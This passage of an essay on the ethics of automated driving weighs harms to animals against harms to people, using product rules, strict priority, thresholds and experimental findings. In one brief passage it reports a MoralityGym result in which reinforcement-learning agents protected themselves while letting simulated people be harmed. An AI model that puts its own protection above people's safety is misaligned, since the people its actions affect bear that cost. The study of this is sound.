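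However, the article argues that the rules are wrong. It says that every killing harms an animal's inherent worth, and that some also harm its well-being, by making it suffer as it dies or taking away a good future. *Killing in the Name of 3R?* also urges committees to weigh death as a harm. The attitudes behind Ana's table may therefore partly reflect a habit of ignoring animals' deaths. But correcting this would not necessarily make the ratio the same for dogs as for people. A three-month injury takes a smaller share of the woman's remaining life than of the dog's, so death should outweigh the injury by more for her.

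Ana could keep the product rule by measuring severity separately for each species. If she gives a dog's death an absolute severity of 0.1 and its broken leg a severity of 0.01, a weight of 0.5 produces exactly the scores in her table. But so does a weight of 1 with severities of 0.05 and 0.005, or a weight of 0.25 with severities of 0.2 and 0.02. With a separate list of severities for each species, designers can make the product rule fit any table. The rule then constrains the scores only if something other than these judgements determines the severities, such as an estimate of how much welfare each victim loses.

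Step 2 can at least be tested as a claim about what people believe. Researchers could vary the severity of the harm for each kind of victim. *How does the method change what we measure?* (2019) noted that studies of traffic dilemmas had not yet done this systematically.

### Adding up harms to several victims

The five steps concern one victim at a time. Adding the scores for several victims also requires assuming that how much one victim's harm matters does not depend on what happens to the others.

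People who care about fairness may reject the option with the lowest total score. Suppose one option gives a single cyclist a risk score of 0.040, and another gives four pedestrians a score of 0.011 each, or 0.044 in total. Under the product rule, the first option is slightly better. Someone who wants to protect whoever faces the greatest risk would choose the second, because each pedestrian's risk is only about a quarter of the cyclist's.

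*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) combines both ideas in an algorithm designed to minimise total risk and give priority to the worst-off. The algorithm is also designed to treat people equally, take account of responsibility and set a maximum acceptable risk. Designers could add status weights to the total, but they would again have to decide whether the weights affect who counts as worst off. Otherwise, priority for the worst-off could favour a dog facing certain death over the woman, because the dog is worse off in victim-relative terms.

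European rules on animal research depart further from summing harms. According to *Solving the riddle by puzzling it out*, a project's severity category depends on the animal that suffers most, and the number of animals is secondary. This prevents a small reduction in suffering for each of many animals from justifying severe suffering for one. However, a car that strictly followed the same principle would rank killing one dog and killing ten as equally bad.

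### Why both scales need a true zero

The product rule can give contradictory answers if status or severity is on the wrong kind of scale. Suppose a person with a status weight of 10 suffers a harm of severity 1, and a dog with a status weight of 1 suffers a harm of severity 8. The person's harm scores 10 and the dog's scores 8, so the person's harm is worse under the rule.

The zero point of an interval scale is arbitrary, so subtracting 0.5 from both severities should not affect the decision. The dog's harm is still 7 units more severe than the person's. But the scores are now 10 × 0.5 = 5 for the person and 1 × 7.5 = 7.5 for the dog, so the decision is reversed and the dog's harm now ranks as worse.

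Moving the zero of the status weights causes the same problem. If we keep the original severities and add 1 to both weights, the person's harm scores 11 and the dog's scores 16. Changing the unit is harmless. For example, doubling both severities gives scores of 20 and 16, so the person's harm is still worse by the same proportion. The rule therefore needs ratio scales for both quantities, with a severity of zero meaning no harm and a weight of zero meaning that the victim does not count.

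If harm is the difference between how well off the victim is and how well off they would have been, we can set the zero for severity without knowing which level of well-being is neutral. Differences on an interval scale form a ratio scale, so a rise of 20 degrees Celsius is twice a rise of 10 degrees. But comparing a dog's loss with a person's also requires a unit of well-being that is the same size for both, which is much harder to find than the zero.

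Many scales for harm to animals only rank harms by severity. *A scoping review of ethical decisions and decision tools* describes tools for judging experiments on animals, including one from 1986 that grades harm as low, intermediate or high. Suppose a designer turns these grades into 1, 2 and 3, and gives a person twice the moral weight of a dog. A high harm to the dog then scores 3 and a low harm to the person scores 2. If the designer had instead chosen 1, 1.2 and 1.5, which keep the grades in the same order, the dog's harm would score 1.5 and the person's would still score 2, making the person's harm the worse one.

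The argument for multiplying also provides a way to build a better scale, by asking what risk of death people would accept to avoid an injury. The Department of Transportation's fractions already draw partly on questions of this kind. If a 30% risk of death is as bad as an injury that is sure to happen, the injury has a severity of 0.3, since death scores 1 and no harm scores 0. Vets and owners would have to answer on a dog's behalf.

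### The dog and the woman, with assumed numbers

To apply the product rule, suppose that braking is certain to kill the dog and that swerving has a 5% chance of causing the woman an injury of severity 0.3, slightly above the US Department of Transportation's figure for a "severe" injury. Her expected severity is 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015.

The break-even ratio is the ratio of her status weight to the dog's at which the two options are equally bad:

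break-even ratio = dog's expected severity / woman's expected severity

In victim-relative terms the dog's death scores 1, so the break-even ratio is 1 / 0.015, or about 67. The car should brake and kill the dog if the woman's moral weight is more than 67 times the dog's, and swerve towards her if it is less. If the dog's death instead scores 0.1 in absolute units, the break-even ratio is about 6.7.

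These are two descriptions of the same judgement. On the absolute scale, the woman's death is already ten times as severe as the dog's, so a weight of 6.7 makes it 67 times as bad overall. Designers can check weights for mistakes by converting them into numbers of deaths in this way. Anyone who thinks one person's death is worse than the deaths of 67 dogs should program the car to brake, whichever scale they use.

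The result also depends heavily on the injury. The next table keeps the 5% risk and uses the department's severities, along with the assumed 0.3.

| Harm to the woman | Severity | Break-even ratio if the dog's death scores 1 | Break-even ratio if the dog's death scores 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor injury | 0.003 | 6,667 | 667 |
| Serious injury | 0.105 | 190 | 19 |
| Assumed injury | 0.3 | 67 | 6.7 |
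| Critical injury | 0.593 | 34 | 3.4 |
| Death | 1 | 20 | 2 |

Someone who gives the woman a hundred times the dog's weight in victim-relative terms would therefore have the car swerve if she risks a serious injury, but brake if she risks the assumed one. The car would have to predict her injury accurately enough to distinguish the two cases. Its estimate of the probability matters just as much. If the risk of the assumed injury is 2% instead of 5%, the break-even ratio rises from 67 to 167, and the same person would switch from braking to swerving.

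Valued at the $10,000 that Carlson and colleagues recommend, the loss to the dog's owner adds about 0.0007 of a human death to the score for braking and raises the break-even ratio from 67 to about 70. Her loss therefore matters only if the decision is already very close.

The third option, hitting the empty parked car, makes more difference. Damage of $20,000 equals about 0.0014 of a human death, roughly a tenth of the score for the risk to the woman. The dog's death scores less than the damage only if the woman's weight is more than 710 times the dog's in victim-relative terms, or 71 times in absolute terms. At any lower ratio, the car should hit the parked car if it can, so the ratio of 67 matters only when it can't.

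### Counting the same capacities twice

Some capacities, such as the ability to plan, make death a greater loss for a person than for a dog. Kagan also includes them among his reasons for giving people a higher moral status. If designers raise the numbers for both moral status and harm severity because of these capacities, they may count the same difference twice.

This can easily happen by accident. Suppose a company sets the dog's death at 0.1 in absolute units because a person loses more by dying. It then surveys the public, who say on average that one person's death is as bad as the deaths of 20 dogs, so it sets the woman's status weight at 20 times the dog's. Its cars now treat her death as 200 times as bad as the dog's, although the people surveyed said only 20 times and had probably already considered how much more a person loses.

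To match the survey, the weight should have been 2, since 2 × 10 = 20. With an absolute severity of 0.1 and the assumed injury, the break-even ratio is 6.7. A weight of 2 is below this ratio, so the car should swerve towards the woman, but the company's weight of 20 makes it brake.

A company can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose a philosopher says that a person's interests count twice as much as a dog's equal interests, and the company applies this weight of 2 to victim-relative severity. Its cars will then treat a person's death as only twice as bad as a dog's, because the calculation leaves out the person's greater loss.

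It can be right to count a capacity in both moral status and harm severity, because one fact can matter in two ways. A small child's dependence on her parents makes neglect both more harmful to her and a worse betrayal. Similarly, the ability to run one's own life could make death a greater loss and also give other people a separate reason not to interfere. The designers would have to show that this separate reason exists, and they could not do so just by repeating how much the person loses.

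One test is to imagine a harm that is equally severe in absolute terms for a person and a dog, such as a minute of equally intense pain with no later effects. If the person's pain still matters more, her higher weight reflects something that severity leaves out. If it doesn't, and the only reason for her higher weight was that people usually lose more, the weights should be equal. The test is hard to apply because people who imagine a dog in pain may not imagine pain as intense as their own.

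Designers could avoid the problem by estimating how bad each harm is overall, without separating status from severity. They could survey people on how many dogs' deaths are as bad as one person's death, and how many dogs' broken legs are as bad as one person's broken leg. The result would be the table of scores that the product rule was meant to replace. It needs more numbers, but nobody has to decide how much of the difference comes from status, and designers could also use the answers to check whether a single weight fits both cases.

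### The objection from equal consideration

Singer's principle of equal consideration rules out unequal moral status weights. If a person and a dog suffer equally intense pain for the same length of time, weights of 10 and 1 make the person's pain count ten times as much. But absolute severity already includes how the pain feels and how it affects the rest of the victim's life, so a defender of Singer can ask what else could make the person's pain worse.

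Kagan replies that how much a pain matters morally depends on the victim's status as well as on how bad the pain is for the victim. The objection assumes that equal interests must count equally. Believers in a hierarchy of moral status deny this, so repeating the principle does not refute them.

The common view behind Kagan's argument about the mouse, that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off, can be used to support him. People who hold this view do not think it is a prejudice, although a better-off person would gain just as much. So it seems coherent to say that harms of equal size can differ in importance.

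Singer's defender can accept this and still see a difference. How badly off someone is depends on their well-being, which the benefit is supposed to improve. It is less clear why the ability to plan a career should make a burnt hand matter more. The link seems closer when the harm interferes with the ability itself, as death and brain damage do. Someone persuaded by this might give extra weight to people's deaths and disabling injuries but not to their ordinary pain. This position is reasonable, but it conflicts with step 2 of the argument for multiplying, because death would then outweigh pain by more for people than for dogs even in absolute terms.

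Kagan's reply therefore seems to show that unequal weights are possible, but not that they are right or that one weight should cover every kind of harm. It shifts the dispute to his positive argument that status rises with capacities.

The choice between these views can change the decision when the harms are injuries. If the dog has the welfare range estimated for pigs, the woman's death is twelve times as bad as the dog's even with equal status weights, but the gap is much smaller for pain. Suppose that braking hard gives a passenger a 10% risk of a minor neck injury, while braking gently is certain to break a dog's leg. The passenger's expected severity is 0.1 × 0.003 = 0.0003. If the fracture ruins three months of the dog's life, its absolute severity is about 0.003 with the same welfare range. With equal status weights, the dog's fracture is about ten times as bad as the passenger's risk,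 so the car should brake hard. It should brake gently only if the passenger's status weight is more than about ten times the dog's.

### The agent-deed-consequences model

The product rule covers only who might suffer and how much. Many people also care about why someone acted and whether they broke a rule. Dubljević (2020), in *Toward Implementing the ADC Model of Moral Judgment in Autonomous Vehicles*, proposes an agent-deed-consequences model that includes all of these. In this model, people quickly evaluate the agent's character and intentions, the deed itself and its consequences as positive or negative, and the three evaluations combine into an overall judgement. For example, a bad deed seems less bad if the agent meant well and things turned out well.

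*Morality on the road* (2025) illustrates the model with two easy cases. In the first, an ambulance driver drives carefully and the badly burned patient recovers, so all three components are positive. In the second, a terrorist rams pedestrians and kills several, so all three are negative. Judgements become harder when the components conflict.

Multiplying the three evaluations would not work. Suppose we score each one +1 if it is good and −1 if it is bad. A malicious driver who breaks the rules but hurts nobody would get −1 × −1 × +1 = +1, the same as a driver who did everything right. Adding the scores gives −1, which is much closer to what most people would think.

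Cecchini and Dubljević, in *Moral Complexity in Traffic* (2025), use the model to classify the decisions of automated driving systems. They identify three components of moral judgement in traffic (driving style, compliance with traffic rules and the distribution of risk) and suggest separate ethical settings for each. This division does not require status weights or a product of status and severity. Designers could still use the product rule within the risk component, to compare the risks that a manoeuvre imposes on different victims.

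Dubljević's main example of what a purely harm-based rule leaves out is a malicious driver. In an article from NC State, his university, he imagines a self-driving car that must choose between a car with five people in it and a pedestrian. The five are terrorists exploiting the software to kill the pedestrian, so saving the larger number no longer seems right. The product rule could represent this only by lowering the terrorists' status weights, which seems to misdescribe the case, since people can be responsible for a danger without losing their moral status. A separate factor for responsibility would be clearer, although a car could rarely know anyone's intentions. Dubljević thinks tests such as driving simulations are needed before "ethical" vehicles share the road with people.

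The evidence that people judge traffic in this way is mixed. Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, analysed ratings from 457 professional ethicists. Each judged a story about a mother driving her child to school and another about a man taking a cat to the vet. The researchers varied whether the driver was a good or bad person, obeyed or broke a traffic rule, and avoided or had a minor collision. About half the ethicists read the stories and the rest watched computer-generated videos, and they rated what the driver did from 1 to 10. These are the differences between the average ratings for the good and the bad version of each component:

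| Component | Text | Video | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's character | 1.06 | 3.72 | 2.39 |
| Obeying the rule | −1.37 | 1.66 | 0.14 |
| Avoiding a collision | 1.97 | 0.13 | 1.05 |

Character mattered most overall. The negative figure means that ethicists who read the stories rated drivers who broke a rule more favourably than drivers who obeyed it. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that some readers may have imagined circumstances that justified the violation, but their study design cannot confirm this. The ethicists' preferred moral theories did not detectably affect their judgements. The researchers take this as support for designing cars around shared ethical judgements.

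This agreement may not extend to serious crashes, since the worst outcome in these stories was a minor collision. Character could easily matter less if somebody might die. It also matters less when a car is choosing between manoeuvres, because the car's design and purpose are the same whether it brakes or swerves. Cecchini and colleagues treat a car's driving style as something like character, but driving style describes how the car drives in general, so it helps little with a single choice between the dog and the woman.

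The deed component can affect that choice. If swerving means crossing a solid line or mounting the kerb, designers could add a rule-breaking penalty to the score for the risk to the woman. They would then have to decide how large a risk of injury is equivalent to one broken rule. The ethicists' ratings could not provide that figure, since the effect of obeying the rule was negative in text and positive on video.

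## Strict priority, thresholds and limits on trading harms

Under the product rule, enough harm to animals always outweighs a harm to a person. If a designer gives the woman 67 times the dog's weight and scores every death as 1, the deaths of 68 dogs are worse than hers. Many people think no number of dogs could outweigh a human life. Strict priority, the simplest rule that fits this belief, ranks any harm to a person above every harm to an animal. Designers who adopt it don't have to decide how many times worse one is than the other.

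### The German rule

The best-known official version is in the twenty rules published by Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which the transport minister appointed. Rule 7 puts protecting human life first when a hazardous situation is unavoidable, and requires designers to program cars to "accept damage to animals or property in a conflict" if this prevents injury to a person. Rule 9 forbids distinguishing between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.

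IBTimes UK's *Driverless cars must kill animals and damage property before injuring humans* interpreted the commission's rule as requiring cars to avoid injuring people no matter what. That is strict priority, but the wording also allows a milder reading, in which the rule applies only when killing an animal or damaging property would prevent an injury. A car can rarely know that killing a dog will prevent an injury. Usually it can only lower the risk, and the rule does not specify how small a reduction would justify killing the dog.

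The seventh rule also does not rank animals against property. According to Engineering News' *What's right and what's wrong in a world where machines drive us*, however, the commission prefers in its report damaging property to injuring highly developed animals. On that view, the car in the narrow street should hit the parked car, if nobody is in it, rather than the dog.

In 2021 the Bundestag amended Germany's Road Traffic Act to cover cars with an autonomous driving function. Section 1e requires these cars to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce damage. If the car cannot avoid damaging one legally protected interest or another, the system must consider the importance of each and give human life the highest priority. If the car cannot avoid endangering one person or another, the system may not weigh their lives by personal characteristics.

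The Act is less strict than the commission was about putting people before animals. This section of the Act does not mention animals, and it gives the highest priority to human life, not to every human injury. A manufacturer could argue that a dog's life is more important than a passenger's bruise, although the section does not require that view.

### A one-in-a-million bruise

Suppose that braking for a dog adds a one-in-a-million risk that a passenger gets a bruise. Under strict priority, the car must kill the dog, and it would have to kill a thousand dogs for the same reason. The US Department of Transportation counts a minor injury as 0.003 of a death, so the passenger's expected harm is 0.000000003 of a death. If the dog's death has a severity of 1, the product rule would give the same answer only if the passenger's moral weight were more than 333 million times the dog's.

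Such cases would be common. The Next Web's *Germany’s self-driving car solution* (2017) illustrates the German rule with a dog that freezes in front of a car on a highway. Swerving could send the car into the guard rail or oncoming traffic, and braking hard is also risky. Even on a quiet street, braking slightly raises the chance that someone hits the car from behind, and steering moves the car closer to one person and further from another. Almost every manoeuvre changes some risk to people, so harm to animals would decide the choice only when the human risks were exactly equal, which would almost never happen. Cars would still avoid deer, but only because hitting one can injure the passengers.

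Measurement error makes this worse. Suppose the software estimates the risk to people at 0.0010000 for a manoeuvre that would kill a dog and 0.0010001 for one that would spare it. Strict priority would require the car to kill the dog, even though the true risks to people could easily be the other way round.

We let people drive to the cinema, although every trip slightly endangers pedestrians who gain nothing from the film. If seeing a film can justify a tiny risk to strangers, it is hard to see why saving a dog's life cannot. This makes it hard to defend strict priority by saying that nobody should endanger a person, even slightly, for a dog's sake without that person's consent. The German commission avoids part of this difficulty because its rule covers only unavoidable hazards. Designers therefore need another rule for ordinary driving, including how hard to brake when a cat might run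 out.

### The continuity assumption

The argument for multiplying status by severity started from the assumption that an uncertain harm is as bad as the harm multiplied by its probability. In expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, this follows from a few assumptions about preferences. Strict priority conflicts with one of them, called continuity.

There are three possible outcomes: nobody is hurt, the dog dies, or the woman dies. Continuity requires that some probability of the woman's death be exactly as bad as the certain death of the dog. It doesn't specify that probability, which might be one in ten million. Under strict priority, no such probability exists, because even the smallest risk to her is worse than the dog's certain death.

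Ordinary numbers cannot represent strict priority. Let *d* be the badness of the dog's death and *w* the badness of the woman's, so that a risk *p* of her death scores *p* × *w*. Strict priority requires:

*p* × *w* > *d*, for every *p* above zero

If *d* is positive and *w* is finite, this fails for any *p* smaller than *d* / *w*. For example, if *d* is 1 and *w* is a million, a one-in-two-million risk of killing the woman scores 0.5, so the dog's death counts as worse. Setting *d* to zero would mean the dog didn't count even on an empty road. Making *w* infinite would make a 1% risk and a 50% risk of killing the woman equally bad, since both would score infinity.

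Software can avoid this by giving each option two scores, one for people and one for animals, and comparing the anim
scores only if the scores for people tie. The mathematician Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that ordered lists of numbers can represent preferences that satisfy the other assumptions but violate continuity. So strict priority is logically consistent. The objection is that some of its results, such as the one about the bruise, are very hard to believe.

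### Testing an ordered chain in MoralityGym

Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026) test in *MoralityGym* whether software agents can learn to follow a ranked list of moral norms, which they call a morality chain. Their simplest chain puts minimising the number of humans harmed first, then animals, then robots. It does not account for how badly each victim is hurt.

The benchmark has 98 dilemmas based on the trolley problem, each set in a small grid. The agent is a robot that must reach a goal square while trolleys run towards humans, animals or other robots. It can move, wait, pull a lever or push someone. The environment rewards it for reaching the goal and penalises it for getting hit. Moral harm is recorded separately, so an agent can do its task well while letting people die.

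Rosen and colleagues trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to obtain a reward. They compared four methods with an agent that acts at random. These are the average scores across six types of dilemma for the chain of humans, animals and robots, where 1 is perfect:

| Agent | What it learned from | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing | 0.051 to 0.540 |
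| PPO | Task reward only | 0.019 to 0.229 |
| PPO-Lag | Task reward, with an adjustable penalty for exceeding a limit on moral cost | 0.019 to 0.042 |
| CPO | Task reward, with each update designed to respect the limit | 0.470 to 0.906 |
| PPO Shaped | Task reward minus a fixed multiple of the moral cost | 0.786 to 0.946 |

PPO-Lag did worse than the random agent in all six types, although it was designed to respect safety limits. Rosen and colleagues conclude that existing methods for safe reinforcement learning often fail at such dilemmas. They repeated each experiment only three times, and they ran PPO-Lag and CPO with largely default settings, so better tuning might change the scores a lot.

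Some dilemmas added a norm against harm to the agent itself. In these, the PPO agent protected itself well but protected people badly. This is unsurprising, since it lost 100 points when a trolley hit it and none when a trolley hit a person.

The scoring guarantees the chain's order only for differences large enough to count as significant. Each norm gets a score from 0 to 1, and Rosen and colleagues choose the smallest difference they consider significant, such as 0.01. They then set the weights so that a difference of this size on a higher norm outweighs any combination of differences on the norms below it. For three norms and a threshold of 0.01, their formula gives weights of 20,200 for humans, 200 for animals and 1 for robots.

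Suppose an agent must choose between letting a dog die and putting one person at risk. The dog's certain death carries a penalty of 200 and a 0.5% risk to the person carries 101, so the agent gets a better score by sparing the dog. A 5% risk to the person carries 1,010, so the agent should then let the dog die. The choice switches at a risk of about 1%. In this case, the chain works like the product rule with a person's weight set at 101 times a dog's, and it satisfies continuity. That makes it more sensible than a truly strict order, but someone still has to justify choosing 0.01 as the smallest difference that matters, since choosing 0.001 would raise the ratio to about 1,001.

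### Ignoring small risks

Designers could keep strict priority but ignore any risk to a person of one in a million or less. The car would then brake for the dog despite the possible bruise.

However, small risks add up. In the simulation by Evans and colleagues, the car makes a new decision every half second. Suppose it follows a cyclist too closely for ten seconds, with a 0.9 in a million risk of injuring her in each half second. The software ignores all twenty risks because each is below the cut-off, but together they come to about 18 in a million, far above it. Designers could set a limit for the whole trip instead, but then a dog that ran out near the end might die because the car had already used up the risk it was allowed on something else.

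The cut-off also creates a sudden jump, because a risk of 0.9 in a million is ignored while a risk of 1.1 in a million outranks the deaths of any number of dogs.

Ignoring small differences in risk between options, rather than small risks, creates a stranger problem. Suppose the car ignores any difference in human risk below one in a million and then chooses the option that kills fewer dogs.

| Option | Added risk of injuring the passenger | Dogs killed |
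|---|---|---|
| Brake gently | 0 | 2 |
| Brake firmly | 0.8 in a million | 1 |
| Brake hard | 1.6 in a million | 0 |

Braking firmly beats braking gently, because the difference in risk is too small to count and one more dog survives. Braking hard beats braking firmly for the same reason. But braking gently beats braking hard, because the difference in risk between them, 1.6 in a million, is large enough to count. Each option is worse than one of the others, so the rule cannot identify a best one. The psychologist Amos Tversky described this pattern in people's choices in 1969. A weighted sum like the one in MoralityGym cannot produce such a cycle, because it gives each option a single number, but it also does not preserve strict priority.

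### Severity thresholds and Ethical Valence Theory

Perhaps people should have strict priority only when they face serious harm. The car could then accept a bruise to a person to save a dog's life, but never a broken spine. This fits many people's intuitions better, but it still needs a minimum probability below which a risk of serious harm does not trigger the priority. Almost every manoeuvre slightly changes the chance that somebody is seriously injured, so without that minimum animals would again count for almost nothing. Designers would also need an exchange rate for harms below the severity threshold.

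Evans and colleagues developed a detailed threshold system called Ethical Valence Theory. Every road user has a claim not to be harmed, and its strength depends on how badly the collision would injure them. Each also has a valence, a rank based on whom the public would find it acceptable for the car to protect. In one example, young pedestrians rank first and adult passengers last. The German ban on distinguishing people by personal features would rule out ranking by age, but Evans and colleagues think it might allow ranking by vulnerability, with cyclists and pedestrians in separate categories.

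The theory keeps rank and harm apart instead of multiplying them. A moral profile determines which one decides the matter. Evans and colleagues describe two profiles:

- risk-averse altruism, under which the car protects the highest-ranked road user unless this puts its own passengers at severe risk;
- threshold egoism, under which the car protects its passengers unless this puts a higher-ranked road user at severe risk.

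In the worked case, the car must hit another car, a young pedestrian or a wall. Hitting the other car is never the best option. A collision counts as severe if it changes the pedestrian's speed by more than 6.94 m/s, or the passengers' speed by more than 7.78 m/s when the car hits the wall.

| Car's speed | Change in speed, pedestrian | Change in speed, wall | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
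|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s (34 mph) | 14.1 m/s | 14.2 m/s | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |
| 7.5 m/s (17 mph) | 5.63 m/s | 6.07 m/s | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |

At the higher speed, every collision is severe, so the altruistic car protects its passengers. Evans and colleagues assume that each manoeuvre has an 80% chance of going as planned and a 10% chance of leading to each neighbouring outcome. The passengers' harm score is 8.77 if the car hits the other vehicle and 15.80 if it hits the wall. Their expected harm if the car aims at the pedestrian is therefore 0.1 × 8.77 + 0.1 × 15.80, or about 2.46. Aiming at the wall gives 12.64, so the car runs over the young pedestrian.

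The profiles' names could therefore mislead buyers, because at high speed the altruistic car sacrifices the pedestrian and the egoistic one endangers its own passengers. The thresholds also make the car's behaviour sensitive to small errors in its estimates. If the estimated change in speed at the wall rose from 7.7 to 7.9 m/s, an increase of less than half a mile per hour, the altruistic car would hit the pedestrian instead of the wall.

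Because the theory counts only harm to people, damage to a wall, a tree or a monument scores zero. Designers could add dogs at the bottom of the ranking, but neither profile would protect a dog if the car's passengers faced the slightest risk. A third profile could protect the dog unless a person's risk was severe. But with the usual cut-off of a 10% chance of serious injury, the car could impose a 9% chance on someone to save a dog, which most people would find far too high. Designers would need a much lower limit for animals, perhaps one in ten thousand. To set it, they would have to decide how much human risk a dog's life is worth, which is the comparison they were trying to avoid.

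The same team later moved closer to the product rule in *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023), which describes several ways to use valences. One turns each person's valence into a weight, multiplies it by their expected harm and adds up the results. Another tries to minimise the largest weighted harm while keeping everyone else's harm below a danger threshold. To set the weights in the sum, they suggest choosing some standard cases, deciding what the car should do in each, and searching for weights that give those results. The weights would be only as reliable as the judgements about those cases.

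### Letting only similar harms compete

Limited aggregation is a compromise between adding up all harms and adding up none. Alex Voorhoeve defends a version of it in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014). On his view, we should add up only claims that are strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. For example, many people's paralysis might outweigh one person's death, but no number of headaches could.

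To apply this to the dog, suppose that "strong enough" means at least a tenth as strong, that status weights are equal, and that a dog's death has an absolute severity of 0.08, the value we get by using the welfare range estimated for pigs.

| Harm to a person | Severity | How it compares with dogs' deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | No number of dogs can outweigh it |
| Critical injury | 0.593 | Eight dogs' deaths outweigh it |
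| Minor injury | 0.003 | No number of such injuries can outweigh one dog's death |

The top row gives the result people wanted from strict priority. In the bottom row, the dog gets the same protection, whereas under the product rule 27 bruises would outweigh its death. A higher status weight for people would give different results. So "strong enough" has no clear meaning until designers put the harms on at least a rough common scale.

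Limited aggregation can also reverse a decision for no good reason. Suppose the car must either kill eight dogs or critically injure the woman. The dogs' deaths add up to 0.64 and her injury is 0.593, so the car should injure her. Now suppose that killing the dogs would also kill a cyclist, and injuring the woman would also kill a motorcyclist. A dog's death is less than a tenth as bad as the motorcyclist's, so the dogs no longer count. The car should now kill the dogs and the cyclist, because the cyclist's death is 1, while the woman's injury and the motorcyclist's death add up to 1.593. One rider dies whatever the car does, so it is strange that the riders' deaths should affect whether it spares the dogs. This is also a reply to anyone who says that dogs should not count whenever a human life is at stake.

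Risk causes a further difficulty. If designers compare harms without first multiplying them by their probabilities, any chance of a human death, however small, means the dog's death doesn't count. If they multiply first, the one-in-a-million bruise is too small to count against the dog's death, which seems right. But suppose saving one dog would expose 10,000 people to a one-in-a-thousand risk of death each. Each person's expected severity is only 0.001, less than a tenth of the dog's 0.08, so none of them counts, and the dog would be saved even though about ten people would die. A single swerve is unlikely to do this, but a setting that affects a whole fleet could spread small risks over millions of people.

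### Utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people

Other philosophers limit trade-offs by asking what we may do to a victim, rather than how similar the harms are. Many think it is wrong to kill one person to save five. Philosophers call such a limit a constraint, and views that include constraints are deontological. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick raised the possibility that constraints protect only people, which he summarized as "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". Kahane and Caviola (2022) point out in *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* that he did not endorse this view.

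On this suggestion, nobody may sacrifice a person for the benefit of others, but one may sacrifice an animal if the benefits are greater than its loss. This differs from strict priority because a car should brake for a dog even if braking gives its passenger a one-in-a-million risk of a bruise. The dog would lose more by dying than the passenger would gain by avoiding that risk. But the suggestion leaves open whether making a person bear a small risk counts as sacrificing her. If every risk counted, nobody would be allowed to drive, so designers would again need a threshold.

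A case involving only animals separates the rival views better than the case of the dog and the woman. Suppose the car can avoid five dogs in its lane only by swerving onto the verge and hitting one. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote influential papers on the trolley problem, thought that killing one chicken to save five was probably permissible. Nozick's suggestion similarly allows the car to swerve into the single dog. Kahane and Caviola compare Nozick's view with five others, and the table adds what each would mean for a car that sums harm scores.

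| View | Kill one person to save five? | Kill one dog to save five dogs? | Kill a dog to save a person? | Use of summed scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Add up all harms, with equal status weights |
| Kant's own view | No | Yes | Yes | Count animals only through effects on people |
| Same constraints for all species | No | No | No | Never use a sum to justify sacrificing anyone |
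| Nozick's suggestion | No | Yes | Yes | Use sums to decide whom to sacrifice among animals, but not among people |
| Equal constraints within each level of status | No | No | Yes | Never use a sum to justify a sacrifice within a level |
| Weaker constraints for animals | Only if the benefit is large enough | Only if the benefit is large enough | Yes | Compare sums, but require a larger benefit before harming people |

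Kagan takes Nozick's suggestion seriously because it seems to match how people think about animals. He imagines that we could save five rabbits only by killing a sixth, and expects most people to accept killing it. He still rejects the suggestion, for much the same reasons that he defends degrees of status, and recommends that people who accept constraints extend weaker ones to animals. Kahane and Caviola's experiments suggest that most people's judgements fit Kagan's view better than Nozick's suggestion.

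Designers could express weaker constraints with a multiplier, *k*. The car could sacrifice a victim only if this prevented more than *k* times the harm it caused, and *k* would be higher for people. If *k* were 3 for dogs, the car could swerve into one dog to save five but not to save two. If *k* were 1,000 for people, the car could not sacrifice one person to save five.

A status weight affects how bad a dog's death is, whatever causes it, while the multiplier *k* affects only whether the car may cause that death to prevent other harms. Combining the two into one number would give the wrong answer in the case of the six dogs. All six have the same status weight, so changing it leaves the ratio of five deaths to one unchanged, and the car would swerve even if *k* were 10, which should prevent it from swerving.

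## What experiments show about how people rank victims

Several of the rules for limiting trade-offs are appealing partly because of claims about what most people think, and designers can set weights by working backwards from people's judgements. Researchers have studied these judgements with a driving simulation, an online game and questionnaires, and have put some of the same questions to language models. People generally rank humans above animals and animals above objects. It is much harder to learn how far apart people place them, because many of the experiments record only which victim people choose.

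### A virtual car without brakes

Sütfeld and colleagues had 105 people wear headsets and drive a virtual car down a suburban road. In each trial, two obstacles emerged from fog, one in each lane. Participants could not brake and could only switch lanes, using the arrow keys, until about 15 metres before impact. They had four seconds to choose in the slow trials and one second in the fast ones. The screen went black just before the collision.

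The 17 obstacles included objects, animals, people and groups. In some trials one lane was empty, so anyone who hit the obstacle in the other lane had presumably pressed the wrong key. Each person made nine choices at each speed. Most participants were students or visitors to a philosophy conference, and 76 of the 105 were men, so they do not represent drivers in general.

The analysis excludes four people. One had partly misunderstood the task, and the other three had made choices that contradicted the model's predictions in more than half of their trials. Excluding those three raises the model's measured accuracy, but by no more than about three percentage points.

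Sütfeld and colleagues compared three models for predicting which obstacle people would spare. The first gave a separate number to each of the 153 possible pairs of obstacles. The second gave each obstacle a single value and predicted choices from the difference between the two values. The third and simplest used five categories, which were the empty lane, objects, animals, people, and groups of people and animals. They tested each model on choices they had not used to fit it.

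| Model | Fitted numbers | Accuracy with four seconds | Accuracy with one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number per pair | 155 | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| One value per obstacle | 20 | 91.6% | 80.8% |
| One value per category | 7 | 91.2% | 80.5% |

Each model also has one parameter for any preference for the left lane and another for any tendency to stay in the starting lane. The pair model can represent every pattern that the others can, but it predicts new choices slightly worse. With only about six trials for each pair at each speed, many of its parameters probably reflect chance.

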